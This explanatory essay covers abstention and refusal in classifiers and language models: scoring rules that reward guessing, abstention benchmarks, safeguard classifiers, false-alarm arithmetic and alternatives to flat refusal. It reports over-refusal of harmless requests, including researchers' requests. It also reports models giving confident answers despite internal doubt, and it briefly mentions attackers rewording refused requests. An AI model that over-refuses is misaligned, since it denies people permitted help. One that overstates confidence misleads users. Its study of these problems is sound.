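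A programming or design error can also make a certifier approve an answer it should refuse. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, 2025) reports that a published certifier approved any answer for which all the classes had exactly the same score. Such an input is as ambiguous as possible, and the smallest change could decide its label, but the certifier treated it as safe against changes of any size. Tobler confirmed that an attacker with full knowledge of a network could find such inputs for three standard image collections.

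### Guarantees against forced refusals

Lorenz and colleagues ask for a kind of guarantee on forced refusals that requires knowing how far inputs lie from the boundary. Balcan and colleagues extend Rivest and Sloan's reliable and useful learning in this direction, with a learner that either abstains or gives a label with a reliability radius. In one version, the label is guaranteed to be right for the original input if an attacker has moved it by less than that radius. The basic method, like Rivest and Sloan's, keeps every rule that fits the examples, and the radius is the distance over which all these rules agree.

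Suppose the examples show only that the boundary between red and green lies somewhere between −0.5 and 0.5. All the remaining rules agree on points above 0.5, so an input at 3 has a radius of 2.5. If an attacker moves it to 2, the radius falls to 1.5. An operator who needs a radius of at least 1 after a move of 1 can therefore rely only on inputs at 2.5 or above. If the exact boundary were known, inputs at 2 or above would be enough. More training examples near the boundary would narrow this gap.

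Balcan and colleagues prove that no other learner of this type can guarantee a larger radius at any point. They also define a "safely-reliable region" to account for attackers who move inputs to shrink the radius. They show that this region can be large when the boundary is a straight line or plane and the data follow a bell curve or a similar distribution. Their basic guarantee, like Rivest and Sloan's, assumes that one of the rules is exactly right, so it doesn't cover the blurred signal.

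## Refusals by language models and their safeguards

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes its answer word by word instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. It can still decline to answer, either because it is unsure of the answer, for example when someone asks for the birthday of an obscure person, or because the request is harmful, even though it may be able to answer.

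Refusing because of doubt and refusing because a request seems harmful both lower availability, since the user gets no answer. Only the first is abstention in the sense used so far. A safeguard that blocks a request has classified it as harmful, and that classification can be wrong like any other. Models sometimes give the wrong kind of refusal. When *Know2Guess* (2026) tested the knowledge of small open models, 67 per cent of one model's outputs were policy refusals, which are meant for forbidden requests.

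### The scoring argument

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that models guess because the usual tests reward guessing. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

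Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns 1, silence earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), then a model whose answer is right with probability p has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. This is Chow's rule with an abstention cost of 1 − t.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if p = 0.60 | If p = 0.80 | If p = 0.95 |
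|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

An earlier version of the argument, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), checked ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. It proposes adding the penalties for wrong answers to these tests, because a separate test of false answers has little influence if the main ones still reward guessing. (It lists the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

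Kalai and colleagues also show how the usual scoring discourages a simple safety measure. They had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers were inconsistent. This reduced wrong answers for every model, but it also reduced right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

Better accuracy doesn't remove the need to abstain. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that some questions are unanswerable however large the model is. Kalai and colleagues add that a model trained only to predict text will also make errors on facts that rarely appear in its training data. In a simplified setting, they prove that if 20 per cent of birthdays appear exactly once in that data, the model will answer at least roughly 20 per cent of birthday questions falsely. Later training can teach it to abstain instead.

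### Whether models abstain when they should

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. One example asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Other questions rest on a false premise, concern events after the model's training, or have no known answer. The researchers also made mathematics and science problems unanswerable by deleting their background information. A response counts as abstention if it expresses doubt, asks for the missing detail or points out the problem.

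In tests, 20 models abstained almost perfectly on one dataset of unknowable facts and almost never on one of medical questions with missing details. Larger models were hardly better than small ones. Training models to reason step by step, which improves their mathematics, reduced appropriate abstention by 24 per cent on average. Some models expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models carry internal signs that a problem is unsolvable but fail to say so.

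These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. The scores are also approximate, because another language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels only 88 per cent of the time.

A model can do well on unanswerable questions by abstaining too much. In *Know2Guess*, Qwen3-8B declined every unanswerable question, but also 36 per cent of the answerable ones. Mistral-Small-3.2-24B declined 94 per cent of the unanswerable questions and under 4 per cent of the answerable ones. If 100 of every 1,000 questions were unanswerable, Qwen would avoid about 6 more bad answers than Mistral but leave about 292 more answerable questions unanswered. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that the models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones.

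The wording of a question also affects how often models answer falsely. Models in *PhantomBench* gave false answers 33 per cent of the time when asked what an invented concept means, but only 16 per cent when asked whether it exists. An operator could therefore ask the model whether a term exists before asking what it means.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, asked 36 models 6,000 difficult factual questions and told them that abstaining was better than being wrong. They scored each model by subtracting its percentage of wrong answers from its percentage of right ones. Only three models scored above zero, so a program that always abstained would have come fourth with a score of zero.

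The table gives four of the models from that launch in November 2025. The shares of wrong answers follow from the published rates, and the last column shows what a penalty of 3 would have done to the scores:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 5 | −58 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 0 | −78 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | −10 | −109 |
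| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | −6 | −50 |

Haiku ranks last of the four models by accuracy but first with a penalty of 3. The comparison is a little unfair, because the models were not told about the penalty and might have abstained more if they had been.

Jackson and colleagues also report a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not get right. It was 26 per cent for Haiku and 81 per cent for GPT-5. Haiku's rate is low because it declined most of the questions it could not answer. When the models did answer, they were similarly reliable, with about 1.4 wrong answers for each right one from Haiku and about 1.3 from GPT-5. Someone deciding whether to believe an answer therefore needs the selective risk, which is the share of wrong answers among those the model gave.

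### Whether models respond to a stated penalty

The scoring proposal assumes that a model can abstain more often when the question sets a higher penalty for wrong answers. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with penalties from 0.1 to 100. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99 per cent confident. The models kept answering almost everything, even when instructed to use their own confidence to decide whether to answer.

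The researchers then took the decision away from the models. They asked each one for its confidence and applied the correct threshold to that number themselves. These are some average scores on a very hard exam for penalties of 10 or more, scaled so that different penalties are comparable:

| Model | Average stated confidence | Score, model decides | Score, outside threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.69 | 0.00 |
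| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | 76% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 85% | −0.78 | −0.46 |

The outside threshold raised the scores of all ten models in the study, but none scored above zero, the score for never answering. The models' stated confidence was far too high. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, it differed from actual accuracy by an average of 73 percentage points, and a threshold can't correct that gap without recalibration.

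Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separates the effect of the penalty from the effect of the wording. The main test used 12 versions of four small open models. With a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20 per cent of questions on average. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91 per cent. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it reduced it by less than one percentage point.

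Without the line, some versions also made inconsistent choices, such as declining a question at a low threshold and answering it at a higher one. For one version, no fixed set of beliefs could justify the decisions on up to 40 per cent of the questions. Moon also tried giving the models the probability that an answer was right, so that they only had to compare two numbers. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold.

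Larger models do somewhat better. According to Moon, the four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they all scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. A high abstention rate is therefore poor evidence that a model's abstentions depend on the stakes. An evaluator should raise the threshold and check that the model answers fewer questions and abstains on the ones it is most likely to get wrong.

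None of this refutes the scoring argument, which is mostly about what developers would train models to do if the main tests penalised errors. That training may be difficult, though. Moon trained one model on four thresholds. The model answered less often as the threshold rose, but it failed a test that had been set in advance, mainly because its decisions often disagreed with the rule it was trained on.

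For now, a threshold outside the model looks more dependable, if the operator calibrates it on questions like those the model will face. Moon's outside threshold did better than the "I abstain" line at 0.5 when calibrated on the test questions, but worse than the line at 0.75 when calibrated on one collection of trivia and applied to another.

Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, base the confidence score on evidence instead of the model's assessment of its own answer. Their system breaks a scientific claim into conditions, and a separate model checks each one against published text. The system rejects a claim if any essential condition is contradicted but supports it only if there is evidence for all of them, because the researchers consider false support worse than false rejection. Abstaining when the evidence was weak substantially reduced errors for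 all six language models they tried. They assign no penalty to abstaining, and under that assumption the best policy is never to answer, so the operator has to set a minimum share of claims that the system must answer.

### How safeguards screen requests

A safeguard classifier works separately from the model that writes the answers. It can check the request before the model answers, the answer before the user receives it, or both. It scores how likely the text is to be harmful, and the system blocks the text if the score passes a cut-off. Checking the answer is useful because an innocent-looking request may produce a dangerous answer, and an alarming request may produce a harmless one.

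A system can save time by running fast checks first. Sharma, Tapas and Patra (2026), in *Improving LLM Reliability Through Hybrid Abstention and Adaptive Detection*, describe a sequence that starts by checking for keywords and text patterns, which takes under a millisecond. Only requests that remain doubtful go on to slower detectors, which take 20 to 50 milliseconds.

Harmful requests are rare in most services, and this makes false alarms numerous even when the classifier is accurate. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and the classifier detects 95 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of harmless ones:

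| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 95 | About 5,000 |
| Allowed | 5 | About 994,900 |

Fewer than 2 per cent of the blocked requests are harmful. For half of them to be harmful, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01 per cent. A second check on the blocked requests is an easier way to raise the harmful share. If it also catches 95 per cent of the harmful requests and clears 95 per cent of the harmless ones, the system blocks about 90 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones.

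The average of 53 false alarms per harmful request caught also doesn't show how many false alarms a stricter setting would add for each additional detection. Suppose a lower cut-off catches 98 harmful requests instead of 95 but raises the false-alarm rate to 2 per cent. This adds 15,000 false alarms, or 5,000 for each additional harmful request caught.

People whose work resembles misuse, such as security researchers and biologists, are also likely to get more than their share of false alarms. If they send 10,000 of the million requests and receive 4,000 of the 5,000 false alarms, the system wrongly refuses 40 per cent of their requests and 0.1 per cent of everyone else's, a difference that can't be seen in the overall rate of 0.5 per cent.

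### Measuring wrong refusals

Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests. Researchers usually measure it as the share of harmless test requests that a model refuses, and report it alongside the share of harmful requests that it refuses. Both measures are necessary because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on the harmful requests.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, measured how often three small open models refused harmful and harmless requests in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9 per cent of harmful requests in widely used languages such as English and Chinese. In languages with little text on the web, such as Swahili and Khmer, they refused only 43.9 per cent of harmful requests, yet still refused 9.8 per cent of harmless ones.

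In the less common languages, the refusal rate was 34 points higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones. Even with that gap, if one request in 10,000 were harmful, a service with those rates would refuse about 98,000 harmless requests per million to stop 44 harmful ones. Real traffic would probably produce fewer false alarms, since most people's requests are more mundane than those in a safety test. Laboratories' over-refusal figures are therefore hard to compare unless each laboratory says which requests it counted as harmless and how it chose them.

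Aziz and colleagues found that the models' internal activity still separated harmful from harmless requests in the less common languages, but harmful requests scored lower and often fell below the level at which the models refuse. A few labelled examples in each language helped set a better cut-off. This is similar to giving each group its own threshold in an ordinary classifier.

### Disagreement about what is unsafe

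Every false-alarm rate depends on labels, and annotators often disagree about them. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) traces the disagreement to several causes. An annotator may misunderstand the task, for example by judging the user's request instead of the model's answer. The policy may be vague, for example if it prohibits offensive language without specifying whether a teacher may quote it. Annotators may also understand the policy but have different values.

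Better training for annotators helps with misunderstandings, and clearer wording helps with vague policies. Neither resolves a difference in values, and Oesterling and colleagues warn that taking a majority vote may silence minority views. They also note that these causes of disagreement overlap, because clarifying a vague policy often requires choosing between differing values.

To tell the causes apart, they fit a simple model to each annotator's past labels. It uses a list of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, and learns which ones lead that annotator to label a text unsafe. On labels produced by language models, these models were over 80 per cent accurate. When applied to human annotators, the method showed systematic differences in priorities between demographic groups.

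Disagreement between annotators' labels and the operator's policy can easily inflate the measured false-alarm rate when the true rate is low. Suppose annotators labelled 10,000 requests harmless, but 100 of them are harmful under the operator's policy. The classifier in the example above would flag 95 of those and about 50 of the rest. Its measured false-alarm rate would be 1.45 per cent, almost three times the true rate, and the operator might loosen a cut-off that was working as intended.

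### Alternatives to a flat refusal

Some requests are ambiguous because they could plausibly have either a harmless or a harmful purpose. For example, most people who ask which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed want to avoid an accident, but a few may want to cause harm. A model following the safest-output rule would refuse the request if wrongly answering does more harm than wrongly refusing, while a model following the most-useful-output rule would answer it if helping harmless users ranks first.

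In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) train a safeguard to state both a safe and an unsafe reading of a request before it decides. They report better results than existing safeguards on three moderation tests. The safeguard still has to label the request safe or unsafe, while a model that writes text has other options.

OpenAI's safe-completion training, introduced in 2025, teaches a model to give the most helpful answer that its safety policy allows. It shifts the focus from the user's purpose to the content of the answer. When asked about cleaning products, the model could say which ones to keep apart and what to do after an accident, but leave out quantities and methods. This approach most helps people who have a legitimate reason to ask about a dangerous subject.

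The objection to limited answers is that they also help attackers, who may be able to combine several of them. Suppose a limited answer gives harmless users 60 per cent of the value of a full one and harmful users 10 per cent. If everyone the classifier would have blocked gets a limited answer instead, harmless users recover the equivalent of 3,000 of their 5,000 lost answers, but harmful users gain the equivalent of 9.5 full ones. This is worthwhile if answering a harmful request is less than about 316 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. A limited answer can also mislead a user who doesn't realise that something is missing.

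**A less capable model.** A system can pass a suspicious request to a model that lacks the most dangerous abilities. A harmless user then still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one, and a harmful user gets only what the weaker model can provide. This works only if the weaker model does lack those abilities. Its safeguards may also be poor, as shown by the failures that Aziz and colleagues found in small models.

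Systems also reroute requests because of uncertainty, but in the opposite direction, to a stronger system. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained small models to decide, before answering, whether to attempt a question or pass it on. On mathematics problems, the best training method made the right choice 87.8 per cent of the time for one model. Another method was right 79.0 per cent of the time, which was worse than attempting every problem, because that model could solve 81.8 per cent of them.

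If one rule sends difficult requests to a stronger model and another sends suspicious requests to a weaker one, the rules conflict when a request is both difficult and suspicious. The designer has to decide which rule takes precedence. The designer should also tell users when a weaker model has answered, because they may otherwise trust the answer too much.

A clarifying question about the dog's weight resolves the doubt in the drug example but adds one message to the exchange. AbstentionBench suggests that models often fail to detect missing information, so the difficulty is getting them to respond with a question. Clarifying questions are less useful against misuse, because an attacker can claim to be a worried parent. They can help when the user's needs depend on the answer, such as whether an accident has already happened, but a claimed purpose that the system can't check should count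 for little.

**Wider access for vetted users.** An operator can verify the identity of certain users and apply a looser cut-off to them. In the example with 10,000 requests from researchers, suppose 3,000 of the 4,000 false alarms affect vetted users. If the looser cut-off prevents all 3,000 but lets through two more harmful requests from stolen or misused accounts, the operator avoids 1,500 wrong refusals for each additional harmful request. This is a better rate than many changes to the overall cut-off would offer.

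Researchers at large institutions gain most from this, while students, hobbyists and people at small organisations may have no way to prove who they are. Sharma and colleagues propose a simpler version in which the system relaxes its threshold for users with a good history. They tested it with simulated trust levels, so the results don't show how real attackers would respond. An attacker could behave well for months to earn a looser threshold. Their system is also stricter about medicine than about creative writing, which could keep patients from getting answers they need.

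### How many false alarms to accept

Accepting many false alarms can be justified when the harm could be catastrophic. Suppose a needless refusal causes 1 unit of harm and answering a harmful request causes H units. The system should refuse whenever the probability that a request is harmful is above 1/(1 + H), which is about 0.1 per cent if H is 1,000. With that value of H, blocking the 95 harmful requests in the original example prevents 95,000 units of harm, while the 5,000 false alarms cause 5,000. A classifier can therefore still be well worth using when about 98 per cent of the requests it blocks are harmless.

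If H is large enough, however, the same argument would justify refusing almost everything. If H is a million, the system should refuse any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, and the average request in the example has a one-in-10,000 chance. H should therefore measure the harm that a refusal prevents, which may be far less than the harm the user intends. Many users who make harmful requests would do no harm even if the system answered, and some could find the same information in a library.

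Attackers can also reword a refused request and try again. If each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 64 per cent. Refusals then delay a determined attacker by a few minutes, unless the operator notices the repeated attempts and closes the account.

Refusing defenders can make a safeguard do more harm than good, because it may leave other people unprotected. A security engineer who asks how an attack works may be trying to stop it, and a biologist may be working on a vaccine. Suppose each of the 4,000 refusals of researchers costs 50 instead of 1. The false alarms then cost 201,000, more than twice the 95,000 that the safeguard saves. With vetted access on the terms above, their cost falls to 51,000 while the saving falls only to 93,000, so the safeguard is again worth using.

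All these costs are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. But the calculation suggests that strict safeguards are easiest to defend when a subject has few legitimate users and the operator can vet most of them, as might be true of methods for making a pathogen more dangerous. Even a very high false-alarm rate then affects few people. In ordinary computer security, there are many defenders and many of them work alone, so the same cut-off could do more harm than the attacks it prevents.
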